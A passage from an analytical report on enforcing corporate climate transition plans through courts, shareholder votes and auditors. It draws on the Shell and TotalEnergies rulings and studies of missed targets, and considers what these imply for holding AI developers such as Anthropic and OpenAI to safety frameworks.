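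The associations had also asked the court to order specific cuts, including a 37% reduction in oil and a 25% reduction in gas by 2030 compared with 2010, and to stop TotalEnergies from developing any new field for which it had not yet made a final investment decision. The court refused because lawmakers had left the choice of measures to companies. It also said that 1.5 °C is a useful benchmark, but that governments had set it as a goal for themselves.

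A judge can still check that the plan contains "reasonable, concrete and consistent" measures that fit the map of risks, and that the company carries them out. The court has postponed this check until it sees the revised plan. The case returns to court on 21 January 2027 for a review of how the company has included the new measures, according to the court's press release, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026). That hearing is before the judge who manages the preparation of the case, so a decision on whether the measures are good enough will probably come later.

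The associations may also get another chance to obtain specific cuts. They asked for the same measures under an article of the Civil Code that lets courts order reasonable steps to prevent environmental damage. The court put that claim on hold as well, so for now its refusal to set a target applies only to the vigilance law.

### The two judgments side by side

| | Shell, appeal judgment of 2024 | TotalEnergies, judgment of 2026 |
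|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Unwritten standard of care | Statute of 2017 |
| Does the duty cover customers' emissions? | Yes | Yes |
| What was wrong? | No breach that the court could define | The plan left out scope 3 |
| What must the company do? | Nothing specific | Add scope 3 and related measures within six months |
| Did the court set a figure? | No | No |
| Would competitors replace the sales? | Milieudefensie did not disprove it for resold fuel | Not decided |
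| What happens next? | Supreme Court ruling, expected in 2027 | Hearing on 21 January 2027 |

The French associations got an order partly because their statute required a document and listed what it had to contain. The judges could compare the document with the list and see that the largest risk was missing. The Dutch judges had no such list, and Milieudefensie had asked them to order a percentage cut in emissions that no statute specified.

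In 2026, Germany's highest civil court ruled on climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the court did not accept that civil courts have a role in deciding how far companies must cut emissions.

### Whether a duty without a figure binds anyone

Milieudefensie responded to the appeal judgment by arguing that an obligation without a target is too weak to bind a company, Insurance Journal reports. The outcome of its own case supports this. The judges declared that companies like Shell must limit their emissions, but they did not order Shell to do anything and made Milieudefensie pay Shell's legal costs. Shell was then planning to keep its oil production steady until 2030 and to sell 20% to 30% more liquefied natural gas. The judgment gives no way to tell whether those plans breach Shell's duty.

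The TotalEnergies order is more useful because anyone can check whether the revised plan includes scope 3, even though the order contains no figure. Judging whether the plan's measures are adequate will be harder. Suppose the new plan lists the 342 Mt as a serious risk, and TotalEnergies responds by investing more in solar power and giving customers some advice, but still expects its scope 3 emissions to reach 400 Mt. The associations would argue that measures can't match a risk that keeps growing. TotalEnergies would argue that the law lets it choose its measures and that it has chosen some. The court has said that the measures must match the risks, which favours the associations, but it has not indicated how large a reduction it expects. If it accepts a plan like this one, Milieudefensie's criticism will apply in France too.

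A company's own target can partly make up for the lack of a legally required one. The Dutch judges declined to set a scope 3 target for Shell, but they readily assessed its conduct against its own target for scopes 1 and 2. Similarly, if an AI developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, a judge can check whether it did. However, a company can make itself harder to sue by promising less.

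### What follows for AI

The Dutch judges had an agreed global temperature goal, an agreed global percentage for emissions cuts and decades of research, and still could not derive a figure for one company. There is no agreed acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe, even for the world as a whole. A judge applying a general duty of care is therefore very unlikely to order a developer to keep its models' risk below one in a million, or to decide at what level of ability the developer must stop. A legislature that wants a developer to meet a specific threshold would need to put it in the statute or authorise a regulator to set it.

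One of the obstacles in the Shell case would matter less for AI. Much of the argument was about how to divide a shared limit on emissions among thousands of companies, whereas a single AI model could cause a disaster without any contribution from competitors. Dutch courts have a test that helps them decide what precautions someone must take after creating a dangerous situation. It is named after a 1965 case about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch in a café. The appeal court did not apply the test to Shell because it considered climate change too different from hazards like the open hatch. A developer would be much closer to the person who left the hatch open if it released a model without any safeguards, knowing that the model could help build a biological weapon. Judges could find that developer careless without a numerical standard. They would have more trouble judging a developer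 that had installed some safeguards if experts disagreed about whether those were enough.

The Paris court's check for missing risks would be easier to adopt. If a statute required developers to plan for all severe risks and a developer's framework covered weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control, a judge could order the developer to add it. However, TotalEnergies' own reports showed that the missing emissions were ten times larger than the ones it had included. No similar figures exist for AI risks, so a developer could argue that the missing risk was too small or speculative to include. A statute could prevent that argument by listing the risks every plan must cover.

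These judgments are limited evidence of how courts in other countries would rule. Both come from European civil law systems, the Dutch Supreme Court may overturn one of them, and the other case is still before the Paris court. The French judges left the choice of measures to the company because their statute leaves it there, so their ruling doesn't show what judges would do under a law that required them to decide whether safeguards were adequate.

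Courts can also be much stricter when a company needs a valid assessment before it may operate. In November 2026, in a case about environmental impact assessments, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields without having to set an emissions target. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green, 2026) describes the case as a mix of advances and setbacks for climate accountability. In France, by contrast, TotalEnergies can continue to produce oil while it corrects its plan, because its right to operate doesn't depend on a complete plan.

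## Shareholder votes on climate plans and claims against directors

Campaign groups have to sue oil companies as outsiders, but shareholders can vote on a company's transition plan at its annual meeting or sue its directors. If shareholders reliably used these powers, a legislature could require companies to publish plans and leave enforcement to shareholders. So far they have seldom rejected a plan, and English judges stopped the two best-known climate claims against directors before trial. Shareholders would find it even harder to discipline most large AI developers, because a few founders or a nonprofit control those companies.

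### How say-on-climate votes work

In a say-on-climate vote, the board asks shareholders to approve the company's transition plan or a report on its progress. The hedge fund manager Christopher Hohn started the practice in October 2020, when his fund persuaded shareholders of the Spanish airport operator Aena to demand an annual vote on its climate plan. The idea came from say-on-pay votes, in which shareholders give their opinion of executives' pay.

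A shareholder vote on a climate plan is usually advisory, so a board that loses can keep its plan. In most countries the board also decides whether to hold a vote at all. BP's shareholders approved its plan in 2022 with about 88% support. BP scaled back its planned cuts in oil and gas production in 2023 and abandoned them in 2025, without a new vote either time. About 24% of votes at its 2025 meeting then went against the chair.

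Boards held roughly twenty of these votes in 2021 and about twice as many in 2022. ISS, a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote, counted a number in the low thirties for each of the next three years (*Climate on the Proxy Ballot*, 2026). Only four companies held their first vote in 2025, so the practice continues mainly at companies that had already adopted it. ISS also counted the climate proposals that shareholders put on the ballot, which typically ask a company to set a target or publish more information.

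| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for boards' climate plans | 89.8% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| Shareholders' climate proposals put to a vote | 157 | 143 | 103 |
| Average support for shareholders' climate proposals | 18.3% | 16.0% | 12.1% |

### Whether investors reward better plans

Average support of nearly 90% for climate plans could mean that most plans are good, or that most shareholders back whatever the board recommends. By comparison, directors of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American companies, received average support of 95% in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). Climate plans therefore attract about twice as much opposition as directors, although the comparison is rough because most say-on-climate votes take place outside the United States.

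The clearest shareholder revolt was at Woodside, an Australian oil and gas company. In 2022, 49% of votes went against its climate plan. Critics objected that the company relied heavily on carbon offsets while expanding gas production. In 2024, about 58% of votes went against the next version, which ISS identifies as the first such plan shareholders rejected. At the same meeting, shareholders re-elected the chair with more than 80% support. A year later, Woodside approved a $17.5 billion gas export project in Louisiana.

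Woodside's investors could evidently recognise a plan they disliked, but Shell's case suggests that many investors don't react much when a plan gets weaker. In March 2024 Shell loosened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells and dropped its 2035 target. Support for its plan that May was about 78%, down from 80% for its progress report the year before. If most investors had been judging Shell against the 1.5 °C goal, support should have fallen further.

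Some shareholders may have understood the change and preferred it because they expected to earn more from a slower transition. A vote against a plan is just as hard to interpret. One fund may think the plan does too little, another that it wastes money, and a third that shareholders shouldn't vote on strategy. The results therefore measure how willing shareholders are to oppose the board and are poor evidence of whether a plan would cut emissions.

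### Why support has fallen

Support for shareholders' climate proposals has fallen fastest in the United States. *Investor support for climate action plummets in the U.S* (2025), by the campaign group Follow This, reports that 14 environmental proposals succeeded there in 2022 and none in 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found that none of the environmental, social or governance proposals it tracked had passed by mid-June 2026. Proposals in favour of action averaged about 13% support, though one climate proposal reached 47%.

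Large asset managers account for much of the decline. BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States in 2024. BlackRock says proposals had become too prescriptive or asked for things companies were already doing. Follow This blames political pressure, and Republican state officials had threatened to withdraw money from managers they accused of boycotting fossil fuels. Both explanations are plausible. The proposal that won 47% of the vote shows that investors still distinguish between proposals, but a change in drafting alone is unlikely to explain such a steep fall in three years.

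ExxonMobil sued two investors over a climate proposal in early 2024, which ISS thinks may have made other investors more cautious about filing their own. The number of climate proposals put to a vote at energy companies fell from 38 in 2023 to eight in 2025. The US securities regulator has since stopped advising companies on whether they must put particular proposals to a vote, and activists have sued companies that excluded their proposals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*.

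The decline counts against a popular argument that large investors will restrain companies out of self-interest. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of an AI developer and 1% of every other listed company. Delaying a dangerous model would cost the developer $10 billion, of which the fund would bear $500 million. If the delay spared the other companies an expected loss of $100 billion, the fund's share of that saving would be $1 billion. The fund should therefore vote for the delay even though the developer loses money.

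BlackRock and Vanguard hold shares in nearly every large listed company, so they should be the investors most likely to reason this way about climate change. But a manager invests other people's money and collects a small percentage in fees, so its clients would receive nearly all the benefit while the manager took the political criticism. Pension funds that own their shares directly have better incentives, but most are too small to win a vote alone.

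### ClientEarth's claim against Shell's directors

Directors owe their duties to the company, so normally only the company can sue them for a breach. Since the directors run the company, it may never sue. A derivative claim lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, and any compensation goes to the company. In England the shareholder needs the court's permission to continue, because otherwise anyone with a single share could tie up a board in litigation.

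In February 2023, the environmental law group ClientEarth sued Shell's directors under the Companies Act 2006, seeking to hold them personally liable for an allegedly flawed environmental strategy. ClientEarth owned 27 Shell shares, worth about £600. According to the Law Gazette, nobody had previously used the Act for this purpose.

ClientEarth relied on two duties in the Act. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for its members as a whole, while having regard to matters such as long-term consequences and the environment. Section 174 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. ClientEarth derived six more specific duties from these, including to give climate risk "appropriate weight" and to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's own targets. It asked the court to order the directors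 to adopt and carry out a strategy that complied with their duties, and to obey the Dutch court's 2021 order to cut emissions.

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the High Court judge (Trower, 2023) refused ClientEarth permission to continue its claim against Shell's directors, first in May on the written submissions and again in July after a hearing. At this stage ClientEarth had to show a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if Shell gave no answer. The judge took ClientEarth's evidence at its "reasonable highest" and still found it insufficient.

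The judge rejected the six specific duties. Shell had argued that they were too vague to enforce and that the Act leaves directors to decide how much weight to give each consideration. ClientEarth replied that Shell's board had already made the commercial decision by choosing to reach net zero by 2050, so the court would only be holding it to its own strategy. Shell answered that because the court should not choose the strategy, it should not choose how to carry it out either, and the judge agreed. Publishing a voluntary plan therefore doesn't give a company's shareholders a right to have it carried out.

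ClientEarth's evidence was also weak. Climate Change Laws of the World's *ClientEarth v Board of Directors of Shell* records that the judge gave very little weight to ClientEarth's witnesses because they were not independent experts. Their evidence also did not show a universally accepted method by which Shell could meet its targets. The Hague appeal court later had a similar problem when it looked for a percentage emissions cut to impose on Shell.

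ClientEarth's small shareholding counted against it because the judge had to consider whether it was acting in good faith for the company. He inferred that it was mainly pursuing its own policy agenda, however sincerely. ClientEarth's *Appellant’s skeleton argument* says that several institutional investors in Shell supported the claim, but they held only about 0.2% of the shares. The judge also had to consider the views of other shareholders, which helped the directors because large majorities had approved Shell's climate strategy in advisory votes at its annual meetings. Shareholders who approve a plan without examining it closely may therefore make it harder for others to challenge.

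A company that opposes a derivative claim at this early stage normally pays its own costs. But the judge ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's because the allegations were so serious that Shell had no choice but to respond, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *London, England* explains. The Law Gazette expected those costs to run well into seven figures. Shell had nearly 7 billion shares, so even if the claim had added £10 billion to the company's value, ClientEarth's 27 shares would have gained about £40. Given these potential costs and gains, only a campaign group or a very large shareholder has much reason to bring such a case.

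Freshfields' *ClientEarth ordered to pay Shell's costs* (2023) reports that the judge also refused permission to appeal on 31 August 2023. The Court of Appeal refused permission that November, which ended the case.

### The university pension case

In McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme, two academics tried to sue the directors of the company that runs the main pension fund for British universities. One of their complaints was that the directors had kept investing in fossil fuels without an adequate plan to divest. The academics were members of the pension scheme but not of the company, so they couldn't use the Companies Act procedure and had to rely on older judge-made rules.

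The Court of Appeal rejected their claim in July 2023, three days before the second Shell ruling. The academics had not shown that the company itself had suffered a loss for which it could sue. Their real complaint was about how the company had managed the pension fund, which belonged in a different kind of case. The ruling is therefore little evidence of how good the fund's climate plan was. The Shell rulings are also little evidence of how good Shell's plan was, since a plan can fail even if there is no prima facie case that the directors broke their duties.

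### What a statutory plan duty would change

Judges defer to directors because running a company means taking risks that may look foolish afterwards. If a steelmaker spends £1 billion on a hydrogen furnace and hydrogen stays expensive, a court could easily conclude that the directors should have known better. Directors who expected courts to second-guess them in this way would avoid new technology. Judges also know less about steel than the directors do. English and American courts therefore mostly ask whether directors acted honestly, without a conflict of interest, and on reasonable information. A board that considers climate risk and decides to do little about it can usually meet this test.

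A statute could remove part of that discretion. Directors may decide how much weight to give climate change, but they must obey an Act of Parliament. If Article 22 had applied, a shareholder could have argued that a board without a transition plan was exposing the company to a fine. For a company with Shell's 2023 turnover, the lowest maximum fine that the directive allowed would have been about $16 billion. The court could have established that the company had no plan even without an accepted method for cutting emissions.

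The statute would help a shareholder less if the company had a plan but was carrying it out slowly. Under a best-efforts standard, the judge would again have to decide how hard the directors should have tried. The shareholder would still need permission to sue, and a court might ask why the regulator hadn't acted. ClientEarth had one legal standard to rely on, the 2021 Dutch order, but the judge did not accept that the order gave the directors a separate duty to Shell. A domestic statute would be harder to dismiss than a foreign court order that was under appeal.

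The American case Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) is a better precedent for a claim about safety. A shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board appeared to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. Managers had dealt with food safety rules and inspections, but the court held that this did not replace oversight by the board.

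An AI developer's board that never discussed the company's dangerous-capability tests would be in a similar position. A law requiring a safety framework would strengthen the claim against the directors, because they could hardly say they didn't know the subject was important. The claim would be much weaker against a board that received regular reports and made a poor decision, because Marchand requires only a good-faith effort to monitor the risk.

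### Who holds the votes at AI developers

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its ordinary investors can vote but have almost no chance of outvoting the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share.

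If investors proposed an advisory vote on Anthropic's safety framework, and 60% of the ordinary shares backed it but the founders' Class F share opposed it, the proposal would receive about 30% of the total vote and fail. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, so outsiders could then decide the result. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company's stock, so their control far exceeds their financial stake.

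Anthropic also has an owner whose purpose is to protect its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company's success. The trust holds another special share, which according to the S-1 generally allows it to elect and remove a majority of the board. However, it cannot secure that majority alone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, while shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

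If the trustees thought Anthropic was ignoring its safety framework, they could replace three directors on their own, one short of a majority, but they couldn't order the company to delay a model. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust still has more influence than any outside shareholder. Its role will grow if the founders leave, because the Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining.

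OpenAI's arrangement gives a nonprofit more direct power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company's board along with a stake of about 26%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Microsoft's slightly larger stake of 27% did not give it control. The restructuring also involved agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the nonprofit veto the release of new models, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

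Under the agreement with Delaware, OpenAI's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. No climate plan has given an owner comparable power to stop a product. The Foundation's power was weakened in 2025 because nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board and would mostly have been reviewing their own decisions. The attorneys general can enforce the agreements if the directors fail to, which makes the arrangement partly a form of public regulation.

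At Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, founders hold a majority of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. Other shareholders can embarrass management with a large protest vote, but they can't outvote the founders.

### Suing the directors of an AI developer

In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a claim against Meta's directors, a Delaware court held that directors serve shareholders as owners of that particular company and need not protect their other investments. That reasoning would also count against a diversified investor who argued that an AI company's directors should consider the damage its products could do to the investor's other holdings.

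Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have different duties from directors of ordinary corporations because both companies are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute gives the public no right to sue over the balancing duty, so the public cannot use that duty to enforce a safety plan.

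Shareholders can sue if together they hold at least 2% of a company's shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less. OpenAI was still unlisted in June 2026, when *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gave its valuation as $852 billion, so its shareholders would have needed about $17 billion worth of shares. At Anthropic, which is now listed, a modest pension fund could qualify, but a shareholder with a stake as small as ClientEarth's £600 in Shell could not.

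Such a claim would then have to overcome a legal protection for directors, which treats them as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A board could release a model that most safety researchers considered too dangerous and still be protected, as long as it had studied the risk and some sensible person might have agreed with the decision. If a board instead delayed a profitable model, the same rule would protect it from claims by investors who objected.

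A recent case shows how strong this protection is. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, accepted emergency finance in 2025 on terms that would raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but the board's committee approved the deal without one. In July 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed the shareholders' claim in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). The shareholders had argued that the committee should have found a better deal, but they alleged no facts showing that it failed to inform itself about the other interests it had to balance.

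A stronger claim might survive, because this case concerned a loan and the shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and had not been grossly negligent. The judge noted that the shareholders could have demanded the company's internal records before suing. A shareholder worried about AI safety could do the same to look for evidence of what the directors knew when they approved a release. A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has met those objectives.

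The board chooses those standards itself, so it can choose ones that are easy to meet. If a statute required the developer to test every new model for specified dangers before release, a shareholder could compare the test dates with the release dates. A board that knowingly approved a release without the required tests would lose much of its protection, because Delaware courts treat deliberately breaking the law as bad faith even when the company profits from it.

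## Studies of whether corporate plans are credible and change behaviour

Giving regulators, courts or shareholders the power to enforce plans achieves little if plans don't affect what companies do. Auditors have graded companies' published plans. Academics have followed a large group of emissions targets to their end date to see how many companies met them. Economists have compared companies legally required to plan or report with similar companies that weren't. Only these comparisons can show that a legal duty caused a change, and none covers a duty like the one in Article 22.

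### How auditors grade the plans

Auditors agree that most plans are weak, but the share that passes depends heavily on what each auditor asks.

The easiest test is whether a company has a plan at all. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), which draws on a public database of net-zero pledges, reports that 63% of the large listed companies it covers have a net-zero target. Just over two-thirds of those also have a plan, so roughly four in ten of all the companies have both. Far fewer meet Net Zero Tracker's stricter criteria. Its *Intent to integrity* (2025) reports that a third of companies intend to rely on forests and other natural ways of absorbing carbon, but only 4% have a clear, separate target for removals. Without such a target, the same net-zero pledge could mean that a company emitting 100 tonnes will cut 95 and absorb 5, or cut 40 and absorb 60.

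CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data from companies through a yearly questionnaire, asks for more detail. Its *Climate transition plans* counts how many of 23 key indicators each company discloses. In 2025, 47% of companies disclosed at least eight and 15% disclosed at least sixteen, both record highs. In an earlier round, when there were 21 indicators, only 140 companies, or 1%, disclosed them all, according to Sustainable Investor.

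The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), led by investors and supported by researchers at the London School of Economics, grades how 2,000 companies manage climate issues, from level 0 ("unaware") to level 5 ("transition planning and implementation"). It separately compares the emissions targets of 554 companies in 12 high-emitting sectors with decarbonisation pathways. TPI's *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* puts the average management grade at level 3, which means that a company considers climate change in its operations but lacks a strategic plan. In a later update, *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026*, TPI again found 55% of companies at level 3.

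The companies' targets look much better than their management grades. Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies TPI assessed were aligned with 1.5 °C, up from 9% in 2020. As a group, though, the companies were set to exceed their emissions intensity budget by 61%.

The harshest grades come from the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which the research group NewClimate Institute produces with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. It covers a few very large companies in depth. The 2025 edition covered 20 in technology, fast fashion, food and cars, and none reached the midpoint grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025).

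| Auditor | Companies | What it assesses | Result | Largest gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net Zero Tracker | Forbes Global 2000 | Whether a net-zero target has a plan and meets quality criteria | Just over two-thirds of companies with a target have a plan; the vast majority fall short of best practice | Separate targets for removals (4% have them) |
| CDP | Companies that answer its questionnaire | Disclosure on 23 indicators | 15% disclose at least 16 | Capital spending in line with the plan (11%) |
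| Transition Pathway Initiative | 2,000 listed companies | Climate management, from level 0 to level 5 | Under 10% meet any level 5 indicator | Moving capital out of carbon-intensive assets (under 1%) |
| Carbon Market Watch and NewClimate Institute | 20 very large companies | Transparency and integrity of the whole strategy | None reached the midpoint grade | A credible commitment to change the core business |

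Some of the variation comes from the samples. Companies that answer CDP's questionnaire have chosen to disclose something, so they probably do better than average. Auditors also differ in how much weight they give a good target. Many of the 20 companies in the Monitor had targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether targets fit the Paris goals. Yet NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* concludes that none had credibly committed to a business model compatible with 1.5 °C. Few of the carmakers, for example, were moving away from combustion engines fast enough. A carmaker with an approved target, a climate committee on its board and no end date for petrol cars could do well with CDP, reach the middle of TPI's scale and fail the Monitor.

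The auditors also have their own interests. CDP benefits if its disclosure system appears to improve companies, and Carbon Market Watch uses the Monitor's results to argue for regulation. Neither is necessarily wrong, but a legislature that wants outside auditors to grade plans should specify what they must grade.

Corporate plans are weak on funding in every assessment that measures it, and fewer companies pass the more specific tests. Of the 1,260 companies covered by the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Transition planning as core economic strategy* (2025), 25% disclose any figure for low-carbon investment. CDP's *Companies save 54bn through low carbon action* (2025) found that 72% of companies report some project to reduce emissions, but only 11% align their capital spending with their transition strategy. In TPI's sample, just 2% align capital spending with their long-term climate goals.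 The samples differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but the gap between setting targets and funding them is too large to be a sampling artifact. Article 22 would have required every plan to explain and quantify its investments.

A low grade is weak evidence that a company is doing little, because auditors see mainly what companies publish, and a company that fears lawsuits may keep its most precise plans private. A high grade is equally weak evidence that a company will cut emissions, because it may not follow its plan.

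### What happened to the targets for 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Each target covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

By their own reports, 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) kept answering CDP's questionnaire but stopped mentioning their targets before reporting that they had met them. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared". Finland's national airline, Finnair, is an example. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found no mention of the airline's 2020 target in its financial statements for that year, which instead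 contained new targets for 2025 and 2045.

Some companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones, and on average these companies cut emissions about as much as those that met their targets. Others probably expected to fail, since companies in this group were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues could use company figures to calculate the outcome where the missing target was for total emissions, and found that 63% of these companies would have missed. If the same proportion applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, the real number of misses would be about 290, which is 28% of the whole sample and more than three times the number reported to CDP.

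Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain them. The companies that reported missing their targets had not set noticeably harder ones, so ambition doesn't explain those failures either. In the energy industry, only two companies reported failure, but about 39% of targets disappeared, the highest share of any industry.

The misses received little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. Journalists covered just three misses, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted the failure themselves. On average, share prices didn't react. Media sentiment and ratings from environmental rating agencies had improved when the companies first announced the targets, but neither fell significantly when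 the companies missed them.

Companies that admitted missing their targets may have fared worse than the others. Kraft Heinz shares fell about 6% and FedEx shares about 4%, adjusted for the wider market, in the days around the news articles about their missed targets. The following year, both companies faced shareholder proposals on the environment. Two companies can't establish a pattern, and other news may have moved the shares, but these examples might still deter a manager from admitting a failure.

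In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, companies were less likely to report that they had met their targets, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pressure to succeed may make dropping a target less damaging than missing it. Another possibility is that companies elsewhere report success less accurately. Either way, requiring a company to publish its emissions doesn't necessarily make it report what happened to an old target. Article 22 would have required companies to describe their progress every year, making it harder to drop a target unnoticed.

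These results probably make companies as a whole look better than they are. Companies chose whether to set a 2020 target, and those that did were more valuable and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. Jiang and colleagues also relied on companies' own reports of their progress, although they confirmed that companies reporting success had cut emissions more than those reporting failure. The targets covered only scope 1 and 2 emissions, which companies control most directly, and promises to cut customers' emissions should be harder to keep.

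### Whether companies are now weakening their targets

Several well-known companies have recently retreated from environmental pledges. JBS, the Brazilian meat company, now says its pledge to reach net zero by 2040 was "never a promise", according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*. The scorecard also lists PepsiCo, Unilever and Nestlé, which cut targets for packaging and plastic. Those cuts are evidence that companies revise voluntary promises when they become inconvenient, but not that they are abandoning climate targets.

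Broader counts don't show a general retreat. OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC found that 82% of disclosing companies kept or strengthened their targets in 2025, and that more raised their ambitions than lowered them. Transition Pathway Initiative's *TPI Strategic Advisory Committee Reflection* (2025) also found no general backsliding between 2020 and 2024, but its data don't cover changes made in 2025. John Lang, who leads Net Zero Tracker, says in a statement published by the Blavatnik School of Government (2025) that only fossil fuel companies and their financiers are backtracking. The meat company JBS is a clear exception to this.

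A company can also keep a target that it is unlikely to meet. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) summarises a report by Andrew Jones of the Conference Board, a business research organisation. The report found that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a climate target in 2025, but about 58% of those with scope 1 targets were at risk of missing them. PwC's count would still treat these companies as maintaining their targets. If they behave as companies did before 2020, many of the targets will disappear in the years just before 2030.

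### Why comparing companies with and without plans can mislead

The obvious way to test whether plans work is to compare emissions cuts at companies with and without them. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on sustainability, found that companies with ambitious targets made larger cuts. A separate regression in its *2021–2024 in review* linked a robust transition plan to 36.7% higher odds that a company belonged to a group better prepared for climate change, the strongest link of any factor in the model.

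Despite these correlations, the plans may have had no effect. Suppose 40 of 100 steelmakers are close to cheap renewable electricity. They expect to switch to it anyway, so they write plans announcing the change, and their emissions fall by 20%. The other 60 have no cheap alternative, write no plans and cut emissions by 5%. Companies with plans have cut emissions by 15 percentage points more, but every steelmaker would have emitted the same amount without the plans.

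Companies that volunteer climate plans may already be more willing to cut emissions than those that don't, which statisticians call a selection effect. A legal duty helps researchers avoid this problem because it applies to reluctant companies as well as enthusiastic ones. Researchers can measure the change in emissions among companies the law covered, then subtract the change over the same years among similar companies it didn't cover. If emissions fell by 12% in the first group and 4% in the second, the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 8 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

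### The British emissions reporting rule

In 2013 the UK began to require listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but did not require targets or a plan. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies with a control group of other European firms. It found that the rule reduced emissions by about 8% and did not significantly change the companies' gross margins.

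The direction of this result seems fairly secure, but its size seems uncertain. An earlier version of the study by Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14–18%, depending on the method. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a fall of about 16% under the same rule. Any such comparison also has to separate the effect of the reporting rule from that of other UK policies, such as the minimum carbon price for power stations introduced in the same year.

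Downar and colleagues had carbon dioxide data for individual industrial sites going back to before the rule, so they did not have to rely only on companies' annual reports. Without such data, the effects of disclosure are hard to study, because companies often publish comparable figures only once the law requires them to.

The estimates cover only scope 1 and 2 emissions. Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times as large as scopes 1 and 2 combined, according to a CDP figure in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. If a company emits 100 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 and 1,140 tonnes in scope 3, an 8% cut in scopes 1 and 2 saves 8 tonnes, or about 0.6% of its total. The company might have made this cut by paying a supplier to do its most polluting work, which would only move the emissions into scope 3.

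### American laws that required plants to plan

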